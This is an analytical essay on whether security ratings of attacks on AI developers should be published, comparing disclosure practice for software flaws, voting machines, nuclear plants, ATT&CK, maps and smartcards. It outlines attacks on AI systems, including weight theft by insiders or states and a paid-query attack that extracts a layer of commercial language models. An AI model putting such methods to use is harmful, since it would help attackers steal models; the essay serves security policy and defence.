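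Publishing the ratings also lacks much of the benefit of disclosing a software flaw. When a finder discloses a flaw, customers know which vendor to blame, which is probably why disclosure made vendors release patches much sooner. The "average technology company" in RAND's table isn't a specific company that customers could blame. RAND's list of eight urgent priorities is more like a software vulnerability report, because a handful of developers could close most of the gaps it described. RAND could have given those developers the list privately and published it after a deadline. Some of them had something like a preview of the ratings, since RAND consulted 14 people at leading AI companies and showed its experts tentative ratings.

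The finding that attacks end sooner after full disclosure is the hardest to apply to ratings of AI developers. A software patch can protect every customer, and once most have installed it, attackers have to look for something else. Each AI developer has to build its own protection against bribery, and that protection will never be complete. If a public rating led more criminals to try bribery, there is no reason to expect that they would soon stop. But a company can use the table of ratings for years, whereas a report on a software flaw is of little use once the flaw is patched.

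The analogy to vulnerability disclosure fits better for the rows closest to ordinary software, such as unpatched flaws. But the ratings add least in those rows, because attackers and defenders can already consult EPSS or CISA's catalogue, which cover specific flaws and stay up to date.

The vendors' comments to Project Zero about priorities apply well to AI companies, because they concern how organisations behave rather than how software works. A company might attend to the weaknesses in RAND's table and neglect others that matter more for its own security. It might also see that nobody could build SL5 in 2024 and give up on defending against states altogether, much as a vendor might give up on a deadline it can't meet.

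The 5.7 percent rediscovery rate doesn't apply here, because it describes secret exploits and most of RAND's attack vectors were already public. For the ratings, it still matters whether an attacker would soon have reached the same judgements without RAND's help. A leading intelligence service probably would have. There is no figure like Ablon and Bogart's for the middling agencies described earlier.

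The software studies also observed different attackers. Honeypots can't detect an operation aimed at a particular organisation or an attack by an employee, and both are central to the theft of model weights. The billions of automatic alerts that Mitra and Ransbotham studied came from real companies, but they mostly reflect common attacks on common software. A state that spends a year trying to get one person hired at an AI developer would probably not trigger any of these alerts.

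Researchers also could not easily repeat these studies for RAND's table. In the invented example above, publication raised the number of attempts by criminals and insiders from 20 a year to 22. If the number varies by chance around an average of 20, a typical year will differ from that average by four or five. An increase of two would be hard to detect amid this variation, even with ten years of data and even if every company reported every attempt.

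## How have other fields published assessments of who can carry out which attack?

Exploitability scores for software estimate whether anyone will use a flaw. RAND's table also separates strong attackers from weak ones, which makes it more like some assessments outside software. People who protect elections, nuclear plants, company networks and bank cards have all had to assess what attackers could do and decide who should see the results.

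### Voting machines

The Help America Vote Act of 2002 helped American states replace punch cards and lever machines with newer voting systems, and computer scientists warned that somebody could rig them. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, catalogued possible attacks and published its analysis in *The Machinery of Democracy* (2006). Larry Norden and Eric Lazarus had presented the unfinished catalogue at a government workshop in October 2005. NIST's *Developing an Analysis of Threats to Voting Systems* (2005) summarises their presentation. The catalogue listed close to a hundred attacks by then, and left out threats that don't depend on the type of machine, such as intimidating voters.

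The Brennan Center ranked attacks on elections by the number of informed participants each one needed, meaning people who had to know about the plot. An attack that needed one counted as easier than an attack that needed fifty, because each additional person has to be recruited and might talk. Lazarus had considered other measures. Cost did not distinguish the attacks. Time is a good measure of a safe's strength, but it was unclear when to start timing an attack on an election. Counting lines of code or points of vulnerability could have made low-tech systems look safer than they were.

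At the workshop, Lazarus explained the method with a diagram, borrowed from Schneier, of ways to open a safe. Each way requires a certain number of attackers. He then supposed that the owner posts guards outside the building, so any plan involving a night break-in needs five more people, all armed.

| Way into the safe | Attackers needed without guards | Attackers needed with guards |
|---|---|---|
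| Pick the lock | 1 | 6 |
| Cut the safe open | 2 | 7 |
| Arrange for a faulty installation | 5 | 10 |
| Find the combination written down | 2 | 2 |
| Bribe or blackmail someone who knows the combination | 1 | 1 |

The guards make three of the plans much harder, but the easiest attack still needs only one person. An owner who wants to make the safe more secure should therefore deal with bribery and blackmail before hiring more guards. The Brennan Center applied the same reasoning to voting. It imagined a close race in a model jurisdiction, estimated the smallest team that could change the result by each method, and looked for countermeasures that would make the easiest attacks harder.

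RAND's table can't be used in this way, because it doesn't show how much a rating would drop if defences improved. But counting conspirators leaves out skill and money. An attack that only a handful of programmers in the world could carry out alone gets the same score as one that any election worker could carry out alone. RAND's attacker classes account for that difference.

The MIT cryptographer Ronald Rivest called the head count a useful first-cut measure. He doubted that anyone could put a probability on a particular attack, because attackers look for the easiest way in. He thought it was better to ask how difficult each attack is and where the weakest link lies. RAND mostly avoided the problem of predicting which attack someone will choose by estimating the chance of success instead. Some of the problem remained, because its estimates also took into account the attacker's willingness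 to go ahead.

NIST made nearly all of the workshop public, including audio recordings and the submitted papers. One paper described an attacker's method, the resources required, the likely gain and the risk of detection, which is much more detail than any row of RAND's table gives. Douglas Jones, a computer scientist at the University of Iowa, defended this openness in a talk with the heading "A Threat Catalog is not a Threat". He cited a nineteenth-century book on locks and a catalogue of election fraud published in 1934 by the political scientist Joseph Harris. When Harris wrote, reformers were promoting lever machines as resistant to fraud. Jones said that people were rigging those machines long before the public noticed.

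History supports Jones's view that dishonest insiders often know more than the public, but this is less help with weaknesses that nobody can fix yet. Peter Mell, who ran NIST's public database of software flaws, said at the workshop that publishing flaws was beneficial overall, but he also described a flaw that had no fix. It was in a Microsoft component and became known in April 2005. Exploit code was public by September, there was still no patch in October, and some voting systems used an affected program.

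The election officials who objected at the workshop mainly worried that the proposed threats were unrealistic, not that describing them would help criminals. Linda Lamone, Maryland's director of elections, asked for an analysis based on facts, not assumptions. Dana DeBeauvoir, the clerk of Travis County in Texas, said many of the threats came from people unfamiliar with elections and with formal risk assessment. Paul Craft, who worked on certifying voting systems for Florida, thought some theorists underestimated the effort an attack takes. He believed that changing a machine's built-in software would take many people, not a lone hacker. Dan Wallach of Rice University replied that an attacker could exploit a flaw already in the software, which is much easier than writing a malicious version.

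Craft and Wallach were arguing about the quantity the Brennan Center was trying to estimate. Because the process was open, election officials and professional hackers could both challenge the estimates. RAND's workshops offered something similar in private, but only to invited experts.

After the study was published, the computer scientist Michael Shamos told *Computerworld* that its "fundamental premise" was that it is easy to rig a machine to throw an election. Lazarus (2006) replied in *The Real Scoop on Security of E-voting* that the analysis had found such an attack to be, "if not easy, very practical", given the technology and procedures that most places used, and had not assumed this as a premise. Shamos's complaint shows how people can drop a ranking's qualifications when they discuss it in the press.

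The Brennan Center's work reached policymakers. A representative cited the report in testimony to the Senate Rules Committee. The Election Assistance Commission, the federal agency that supports election officials, later sponsored a set of threat trees for seven ways of voting, from touch screens to paper ballots counted by hand. NIST's *Preliminary Analysis of Threats to Voting Systems* examined the possible attackers more closely, including their likely budgets and appetite for risk, and is this field's closest equivalent to RAND's attacker classes. This is evidence that the work influenced officials, but it doesn't show whether more or fewer people tried to rig machines.

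Publishing a catalogue of attacks may also have added to voters' distrust of elections, even if nobody ever used the catalogue. This harm has no close parallel in the theft of weights. One of the commissioners, Ray Martinez, told the workshop about a poll in which 24 percent of a thousand respondents had little or no confidence that their vote had been correctly recorded. But that distrust existed before the Brennan Center published anything, and Martinez thought that frank discussion of threats was part of the remedy.

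### Nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, restricts much more. Its rules define two "design basis threats", which the Congressional Research Service (2012) describes as the most severe attacks that a plant's security force must be able to repel. According to the NRC, these threats have been in its regulations since 1979. One is sabotage that could release radiation, and it applies to power reactors and certain fuel plants. The other is theft of nuclear material that could be used in weapons, and it applies only to those fuel plants.

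A design basis threat sets a single threshold and has no grid of ratings. The operator needs only a description of the attackers it must defeat "with high assurance" (NRC, 2007), not an estimate of how likely each method is to work. RAND's security levels are similar in that each is defined by the attacker class it should stop.

The public rule describes attackers in general terms. Since its 2007 revision, for example, it has covered attackers who may operate as several teams and enter from several points. NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2005), the proposal for that revision, explains that the attackers' specific attributes are in "adversary characteristics documents" that the public can't see. Some of the contents are classified. The rest is "safeguards information", sensitive security detail that people outside government may hold if they follow strict rules. The NRC tightened those rules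 in *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2008). The guidance for operators on how to apply the threat also has limited distribution.

The NRC treats the plants' defences the same way. Operators revised their security plans after new orders in 2003, and the commission finished approving the plans in October 2004. The NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) mentions general improvements, such as more patrols, but omits the specifics, which are restricted.

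The size of the assumed attacking force is sensitive mainly because it reveals what the guards are prepared for. If a public rule required every plant to prepare for a certain number of attackers, anyone planning an attack would know to bring more. RAND published figures of this kind, such as ten people for OC3 and a hundred for OC4, but they reveal much less than the NRC's would, because they are round numbers for broad classes and no regulator requires AI developers to build their defences around them.

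The revision had critics inside and outside the commission. Four commissioners approved the final rule in January 2007, while a fifth, Gregory Jaczko, disapproved part of it, according to the voting record in NRC's *Final Rulemaking to Revise 10 CFR 73.1, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Requirements* (2007). The advocacy group Public Citizen challenged the rule in court, arguing that the NRC had limited the threat to what a private security force could reasonably be expected to defend against, without adequately explaining how it decided what was reasonable. It also argued that this limit unlawfully let cost restrict public protection. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2009.

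Public Citizen complained about how the NRC had set the threat, but secrecy makes such a complaint hard to settle. Without seeing the numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the commission chose them by studying terrorists or by studying what plant owners could afford. RAND faced the same temptation to define threats by what companies could manage, but it published both its ratings and its security measures, so anyone who suspects it of doing so can compare the two.

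The NRC also checks plants through mock attacks, which a 2005 law requires at each nuclear power plant at least every three years. A team from outside tries to get into the plant's vital area and simulate damage to key safety equipment. Operators therefore find out how they perform against a realistic force, although the public never learns its size.

This arrangement fits Swire's conditions for secrecy unusually well, because the NRC knows every plant that needs the details, can order each one to act, and can test whether it has.

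### Known hacking groups

The nonprofit MITRE, whose catalogue of attacks on AI systems was one of RAND's sources, also runs a much larger public database called ATT&CK. It records the techniques that hackers use and links them to named hacking groups. Readers can search it by group or by technique. The security company F5 (2021) notes that ATT&CK also lists attackers' software and includes suggestions for detecting and countering many of the techniques.

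Like RAND's feasibility table, ATT&CK connects attackers with methods, but it contains observations rather than estimates. An entry means that somebody has reported a group using a technique. It does not give the chance that the technique would work against another target. A missing entry does not mean that the group lacks the ability, because a group that is good at avoiding detection may have a short list.

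MITRE bases its database mainly on publicly available intelligence and incident reports, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. It also uses public research on new techniques that closely match what attackers commonly do, reasoning that attackers often adopt such techniques quickly. MITRE updates the database twice a year.

If RAND had followed MITRE's criteria, it could still have listed most of its 38 attack vectors, and some of the AI-specific ones might have qualified through published research. It would probably have had to leave out the few that rest on experts' private testimony, which would have removed some of the risk while shortening the list only slightly. Even a few omissions could matter to defenders, though, because companies are least likely to prepare for methods known only to insiders. The criteria also don't cover feasibility ratings, which MITRE does not produce.

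MITRE makes ATT&CK free to any person or organisation (MITRE, 2019), so attackers can read it too. A group could look itself up to see how much defenders know about it, then switch to techniques that nobody has linked to it. It would be hard to prove that attackers do this, as it is for CISA's catalogue, because a group that uses a listed technique may be the reason it is listed. A group that drops a technique after an update may have been reacting to the public incident report that MITRE relied on. As with RAND's hundreds of real examples, MITRE mostly collects and sorts information that was already public.

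Defenders get more from the sorting because they have to consider many groups at once. One use MITRE (2018) describes is adversary emulation, in which a security team rehearses a known group's behaviour against its own network. RAND's table is too general for this because it doesn't describe any particular group's habits. MITRE (2026) calls ATT&CK "a global gold standard" and says its users range from small organisations to some of the largest American companies. MITRE is describing its own product, and wide adoption doesn't show that break-ins have fallen, but security teams have little reason to keep using a free database for years if it doesn't help them.

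### RAND's three tests for public maps

In 2004, twenty years before it rated attacks on AI companies, RAND published *Mapping the Risks*, a study of what information the government should withhold. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, federal agencies had to decide quickly, and with little guidance, whether to remove maps and other geospatial information from public view. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which makes maps for the American armed forces and intelligence services, commissioned the study with the US Geological Survey as its partner.

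In that study RAND assessed pieces of information rather than attackers. It imagined attacks on infrastructure, military sites and cultural landmarks, and worked out what the attackers would need to know. Information for choosing and finding a target was abundant, but public sources had little up-to-date information for planning an attack, such as a site's internal layout and current security. An attacker would more likely get that by watching the site or from someone with relevant expertise. Attackers could also change their target or method to suit what they knew, so withholding one source would seldom stop them.

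From this the study derived three tests, which an agency should apply in order:

1. Is the information useful for choosing a target or planning an attack?
2. Is it unique, or could an attacker readily get it from another source or by looking at the site?
3. Would the security benefit of restricting it outweigh the cost to everyone else who uses it?

The researchers then searched more than 5,000 federal websites and identified 465 programmes, offices or major initiatives, at 30 agencies and departments, that published geospatial information. From these they picked 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain something sensitive about important sites. They also searched more than 2,000 non-federal websites and collected over 300 alternative sources.

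| Finding | Share of the 629 datasets | Number of datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially useful to an attacker | Fewer than 6% | At most 37 |
| Potentially useful and unique | Fewer than 1% | At most 6 |
| Critical, so that an attack would be impossible without it | None | 0 |

By the time RAND published its report, agencies had withdrawn the few useful and unique sources or put them behind passwords. RAND had picked datasets that looked sensitive, so the share of useful and unique sources among all federal datasets was probably lower than in its sample.

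In 2004, RAND announced a study under the headline "Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists," but the study itself could not conclude whether public federal information gave attackers a special benefit. It also did not consider sensitive information that someone could create by combining sources. That is a serious gap, because a dataset that is not useful to attackers alone can become useful when combined with another. The same problem applies to a feasibility table, which attackers could combine with a developer's own announcements about its security.

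The third test was the hardest to apply. People who live or work near a chemical plant or a gas pipeline need to know where it is, and emergency services and businesses use the same maps. No accepted studies measured the value of public access, however, so RAND could count datasets for the first two tests but had to leave the third to officials' judgement. RAND recommended that the federal government give agencies consistent guidance. In 2005 the Federal Geographic Data Committee, which coordinates mapping across the government, issued guidelines built around similar questions.

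Most of the attack vectors in RAND's later report would fail the second of these tests, since an attacker could find them elsewhere, and an agency applying the tests would then publish them without going further. The ratings could be of some use to an attacker choosing a method, and no other public source has them, so they would go on to the third test, which fewer than one in a hundred of the map datasets reached. RAND's list of eight urgent priorities would probably reach the third test too. *Mapping the Risks* warned specifically about information that reveals weaknesses that are not obvious or widely known, and a list of what the leading developers had not yet done comes closer to that than any rating of an average company.

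Reaching the third test means only that somebody has to work out what defenders would lose without the ratings, not that RAND should have withheld them.

### Smartcards

The organisations that certify smartcards, the secure chips in bank cards and passports, publish their rules for scoring attacks but keep the attack methods confidential. A laboratory that breaks a chip awards points for the time, expertise and equipment the attack required, how much the attacker had to know about the chip, and how hard it was to get samples to practise on. More points mean a more difficult attack. To earn the highest rating, a chip must withstand every attack that scores below a set total.

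The laboratory scores the work of discovering an attack separately from the work of repeating it, since a method that takes specialists months to develop may be easy to copy. RAND's single digit combines the two, so a reader can't tell from a rating of 4 whether the attack is hard only the first time or every time.

The catalogue of attack methods that helps laboratories decide what to try is shared only among members of the certification community, such as laboratories, chip makers and certification bodies. A bank can therefore find out what a certificate means without the public learning how to break a chip. But the bank has to trust the members to keep the catalogue complete, because it can't check for missing attacks. RAND could have done something similar by publishing its definitions of attackers and of success but giving the completed table only to developers and governments.

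### Where the cases differ, and what nobody measured

| Case | What it assesses | Public | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennan Center | Team size needed for each attack on voting machines | The analysis and ranking | Little, if anything |
| NRC | The attack a nuclear plant must repel | A general description of the attackers | Details of the attackers and of each plant's defences |
| ATT&CK | Techniques that known groups have used | The whole database | Nothing in the database, though it draws mainly on public reports |
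| *Mapping the Risks* | Usefulness of public maps and data to attackers | The tests and overall results | The few datasets that were useful and unique |
| Smartcards | Difficulty of attacks on a chip | The scoring rules | The catalogue of attack methods |

In all five cases, people told the public what general kinds of attack or attacker they worried about. When they restricted information, it was usually a fact about a particular site's defences or a method that someone could apply directly. RAND's table contains neither, so it is the kind of information that most of these fields publish.

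The cases differ much more on whether to publish a number for each attack. The Brennan Center published such numbers, the smartcard community shares its detailed knowledge of attacks only among members, and MITRE doesn't estimate difficulty at all. The Brennan Center is therefore the closest precedent for RAND, but it could not have kept its catalogue secret while sending it to everyone who needed it, because American elections were run by thousands of state and county officials, along with vendors, legislators and volunteers. The leading AI developers are few enough to share a restricted document, as chip makers do, but they have no certifier that can refuse them a certificate and no regulator like the NRC that can stage a mock attack.

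None of these bodies measured whether its publication helped attackers. The Brennan Center counted hypothetical conspirators. RAND counted datasets that a terrorist might find useful, not cases in which terrorists had used them. The NRC's exercises test whether a plant can stop a mock attack, so they can't show whether the public rule makes a real one more likely. ATT&CK records real attacks, but it is meant to describe what attackers do rather than explain why they chose to do it.

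The lack of a known disaster is only weak evidence that publishing is safe. Armed assaults on nuclear plants and plots to rig a statewide election are rare whether or not anyone publishes a description of them, and Jones's example of the lever machines suggests that a successful plot may stay hidden for years. Long practice does show that experienced people in several fields judged the risk acceptable. ATT&CK is the best place to test that judgement. MITRE adds techniques on a regular schedule, so researchers could measure how attackers' use of a technique changes after it is listed, and compare that with the change for similar techniques not yet listed. They would have to allow for defenders becoming better at noticing a technique once it is listed.

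## What have AI security reports and developers held back?

In a 2024 RAND report on AI security, Nevo and colleagues published ratings of how feasible each attack vector is for different attackers, but not all the evidence behind them. For the few attack vectors that rest on experts' testimony, the report did not identify the victims. RAND's 2026 report describes a longer list of attack vectors, with public examples, but does not include feasibility ratings.

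### RAND's missing scores

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that experts rated each of the report's 44 attack vectors for all five attacker classes on a scale from 1 to 5, which would make 220 scores. They refer readers to Appendix D for the full results. But Appendix D is about compartmentalization, which means dividing up sensitive work so that few people know all of it, and none of the report's eight tables contains the scores. Nothing in the report indicates whether the omission was an editing mistake or a decision. RAND published the report on 20 July 2026, and its web page for the report carried no correction notice on 26 August.

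Readers get a summary in words instead. The experts judged that every attacker class, including amateurs, could feasibly use exposed credentials, misconfigured systems, former employees, social engineering and attacks through software suppliers. They thought compromising hardware suppliers was much harder for OC1 and OC2. The summary is useful but omits most of what a security team would look for in a table, such as how much more feasible it is for a state than for a gang to get its own person hired.

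The 2024 ratings can't fill the gap. RAND counts 38 of the 44 vectors as inherited from the earlier report, but the lists differ. Direct access to zero-days at scale and model distillation no longer have their own rows in the 2026 report. Even where a row appears in both reports, the 2024 rating for stealing weights may be wrong for stealing ideas, which are much easier to give away.

It is also hard to infer from the 2026 protective measures which attackers can carry out which attacks, while readers could roughly do so from the 2024 ones. Under the 2024 starting rule, measures against attacks that amateurs can carry out belong at the first level. In 2026, RAND introduces auditing of outside software at the third level for insights, which is meant to protect against criminals and insiders, although the experts thought amateurs could attack through software suppliers. Measures carried over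 from 2024 may cover some of that threat at the lower levels, but a reader would be mistaken to infer from the third-level measures that amateurs can't carry out such attacks.

The missing scores might also have cleared up an inconsistency about the scale. One chapter describes experts rating feasibility from 1 to 5, but another describes yes-or-no judgements. If the experts used all five points, a 3 could mean that they all thought an attack moderately feasible, rather than that they were split.

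RAND also openly withheld the identities of the people who made the judgements. It held the workshop under Chatham House rules, which let participants repeat what they heard but not name the speaker. It reported only combined results, and deleted its recordings after transcribing them. Confidentiality probably made the experts more candid, but it also makes their disagreements harder to assess. Most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered advanced physical protection essential against states, while some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that it was necessary or worth the cost. The intelligence experts may have known of cases that the others did not. They may also have recommended their former employers' practices out of habit.

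### One number and thousands of flaws

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) leaves out one number, the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is how many numbers the model uses internally to represent each token. The paper shows that ordinary paid queries could reveal one layer of some commercial language models, a small fraction of their weights. The researchers recovered the whole layer from two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they worked out the width and estimated that recovering the layer would cost under $2,000.

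Before publishing, the team told every company it knew to be vulnerable, and it got OpenAI's approval before extracting the layers. OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder. The paper named the models and described the method and its costs, but OpenAI asked the team not to publish the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Withholding the number achieved little, because within days *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) estimated the width at about 4,096. Changing the services was much more valuable, because it hindered anyone who tried to copy the attack. It also mattered that the companies acted before the team published. An amateur could afford the attack, but it took specialists to invent the method, so publishing first would have given the method to people who could not have worked it out themselves.

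Anthropic had much more to withhold in April 2026, when it announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) reported that over 99 percent of the flaws had no patch yet. Anthropic described a few of the patched ones in detail, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, but withheld the details of the rest under its coordinated disclosure policy. It also limited access to the model to selected organisations, many of which maintain important software.

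For some of the unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from the code, but once Anthropic releases the document, sceptics can recalculate the code and check whether the company was telling the truth in April. Until then, defenders can't tell from the hash which program to protect. The general announcement was more useful to them because it warned security teams to expect a lot of urgent patches, but attackers also learned from it that a strong enough model could find such flaws in large numbers.

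### Weaknesses in unnamed cryptography

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers found them while testing unreleased models. They reported the weaknesses to the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. A weakness in widely used cryptography is harder to fix than a flaw in one program, which can be patched, because it affects many programs at once and the cryptography takes years to replace.

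The companies disclosed that the weaknesses exist, are "in the underlying mathematics", and pose no immediate threat to the public. They also said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer algorithms that NIST chose to withstand quantum computers. They did not name the affected algorithms, and said they were withholding their methods and the exact timelines of the discoveries. Those timelines could help a rival estimate how quickly a model of a given strength can find such a weakness.

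Anthropic had been much more open about similar research earlier in the year. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, named both targets and described the attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use at the time. On 30 November, Anthropic also announced a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards, but independent cryptographers judged it impractical. So Anthropic published the details of attacks that threatened nobody yet, but withheld them when the research concerned cryptography that people depend on.

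In the December case, defenders can act without knowing which of the older algorithms are weak, because the remedy for any of them is to move to the post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own move forward to the first half of 2027. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up too, and that it published guidance on finding and removing several encryption methods it had not approved.

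Even so, withholding the names left an "information vacuum" that people online filled with increasingly dire speculation, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*. Some feared that the encryption behind banking would fail within days or weeks. Neither the companies nor the government had said whether the findings only weakened some mathematical assumptions or broke the algorithms completely. Johnson also called the disclosure process messy and confusing. It involved two sets of findings, the secret ones and the already public theoretical attack on post-quantum standards.

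*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) traces how the warnings came out. On 2 December, the NSA called for an immediate speed-up, which eight large technology companies backed. The same day, American agencies stated that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Over the following days, cryptocurrency prices fell sharply and shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. By the end of the week, an official was telling people they didn't need to hoard food.

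The missing details only partly caused this. Rumours were already circulating that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a famous mathematical problem with implications for encryption, and the government's messages were confusing in themselves. But the episode is a good example of the harm from announcing a danger without explaining how serious it is. Naming the algorithms might have reassured people who didn't use them, but it would also have shown attackers where to look. A clearer statement of severity on the first day would have carried much less risk.

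The secrecy may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses separately, and they noted that "American labs are not the only research labs". If other developers' models are close behind, withholding the method gives defenders a limited time to replace the old cryptography, and the public announcement is how they know to use it.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

Omissions can also change what readers believe about a risk, even when nobody has found a new attack. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to internal data but kept the right to redact anything not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

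METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but acknowledged that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

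Anthropic's explanation could be about commerce, safety, or both. Keeping useful techniques from competitors benefits a company, and slowing those competitors may also slow the race to build dangerous systems. Outsiders can't tell how much each mattered without seeing the redacted evidence, and showing it to them would defeat the purpose of redacting it. METR also reported that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

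The effect of leaving things out is easier to see in a related case. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read a private version of a report that Anthropic had published in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

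The public version was consistent with the company's best estimate but left out the uncertainty, which mattered because the estimate was so close to the threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. RAND's boundary between 1 and 2 has a similar problem. In both cases, publishing the range of opinion would help readers more than publishing only which side of the line the estimate fell on, and it would not reveal any technique.

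METR's right to report redactions is itself valuable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered an earlier Anthropic report from February 2026, noted that the company had relied substantially on unpublished evidence, such as internal tests and a survey of how staff used its models. Anthropic had summarised the results, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to withhold the rest. By November, readers at least had a list of the important gaps.

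### What developers tell the public about their own defences

Anthropic and OpenAI said in their joint statement on cryptography that they had "tightened security around our most capable models", but did not explain what they had changed. Developers often describe their security this way, giving the aim and a few general measures but no way to judge whether the measures work.

Anthropic gave more detail in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), when it raised its security for the model Claude Opus 4. It reported more than 100 security controls and named several, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. It also said that it limits how fast data can leave the systems where the weights are stored. Because the weights are such large files, this limit makes copying them slow, which gives staff a better chance of noticing a theft.

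Publishing that measure is sensible by Kerckhoffs's standard, since the limit still slows a thief who knows about it. The exact limit, or the full list of controls, would be more useful to an attacker and go out of date faster. What Anthropic told the public shows that it has thought about the problem, but an outsider couldn't use it to estimate the chance that a theft would succeed.

Developers are more open about which attackers they are trying to stop. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, this level of protection did not cover attacks by state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Policymakers needed to know this limit to judge Anthropic's promise. The disclosure is useful to states, but the most capable ones would probably have assumed that Anthropic did not claim to be ready for them.

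It can be hard to tell why a company has left something out. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. They may redact material to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material they removed and justify the removal as far as those concerns allow. A developer that removes a list of its security controls may have a good security reason, but the redaction would also hide any embarrassing gaps. RAND had less reason to hide such gaps because it was not rating its own defences.

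### What usually stays secret

The table below compares these cases. "Withheld" means that the information is not public, whatever the reason. In the METR row, "severity" means the estimated speed-up and "method" means the evidence behind it. In the row on developers' own security, "existence" and "method" refer to their protective measures, and "severity" means how likely an attack is to succeed despite them.

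| Case | Existence | Severity | Target | Method | Attacker class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND 2024, vectors based on testimony | Public | Public | Withheld | Public in outline | Public |
| RAND 2026, attacks on AI know-how | Public | Mostly withheld | None named | Public in outline | Mostly withheld |
| Carlini and colleagues, one layer of a model | Public | Public | Public | Public | Not rated |
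| Mythos, unpatched software flaws | Public | Public in general terms | Mostly withheld | Withheld | Not rated |
| Anthropic's July 2026 attacks on ciphers | Public | Public | Public | Public | Not rated |
| December 2026 weaknesses in cryptography | Public | Partly public | Withheld | Withheld | Not rated |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Public | Public | Public | Mostly withheld | Not applicable |
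| Developers' own weight security | Public | Withheld | Public | Mostly withheld | Public |

The first column is public in every row partly because a weakness that a developer found and kept secret could not appear in the table. These cases therefore show what people hold back after deciding to disclose something, but not how often they decide to disclose nothing.

The target and method of an attack usually become public together. Carlini and colleagues disclosed both after the companies had changed their services, and Anthropic disclosed both in July because no system in use was at risk. Anthropic withheld both for most of the unpatched Mythos flaws, and the two companies did the same for the December weaknesses, because people still depended on the affected software and cryptography. But organisations usually publish a general indication of severity even when a fix is years away, because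 defenders need to know how urgently to act.

RAND's 2024 table mostly fits this practice because it gives severity without identifying a target or describing a usable method. A table for a named AI developer would not fit, because it would rate the severity of each of that developer's weaknesses, probably before they had been fixed. RAND's list of eight urgent priorities came closer to doing this.

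The precedents give less support for publishing ratings as detailed as RAND's. Anthropic and OpenAI gave one general judgement of severity for their findings in cryptography, and Carlini and colleagues gave a few prices, while RAND gave 190 ratings. Apart from RAND, the only organisations in the table that specify attacker classes are developers describing whom they hope to stop, and they don't publish how likely those attackers are to succeed. Current practice therefore supports telling the public that an attack is feasible for states or criminals, but offers little guidance on whether to publish a score for every combination of attack and attacker.

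METR told its readers when evidence was missing and whether its conclusions depended on it. RAND could do the same for the 2026 scores by correcting the reference to Appendix D or stating that it had decided not to publish them. Neither would help an attacker, and a security team would know whether it was worth asking RAND for the table.

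## Do AI agents change the balance?

Most of the evidence on disclosure predates attacks by AI agents, which are models that plan and carry out tasks using software tools. Agents could affect the case for publishing a feasibility table in three ways. They might make it easier to turn a general description into an attack, which would help weak attackers most. They might be able to write a similar table from public sources, which would leave little reason to withhold one. And they might let one person do the work of a team, which would make RAND's ratings too low.

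AI agents matter to the decision to publish if they make the ratings table more useful to attackers than to defenders, or the reverse. A rise in attacks alone doesn't change the case for publishing. If agents doubled all attempts, the losses that publishing causes and the losses it prevents would both double, so whichever was larger would remain larger.

### How much a description helps an agent

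*Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, reports that Fang and colleagues found in 2024 that agents built on GPT-4 could exploit 87 percent of a set of known flaws when given public descriptions of them. Later tests on other flaws found lower success rates. *CVE-Bench* (2025) tested three agents on flaws in web applications, and the best success rate was 25 percent with a description of the flaw and 13 percent without one.

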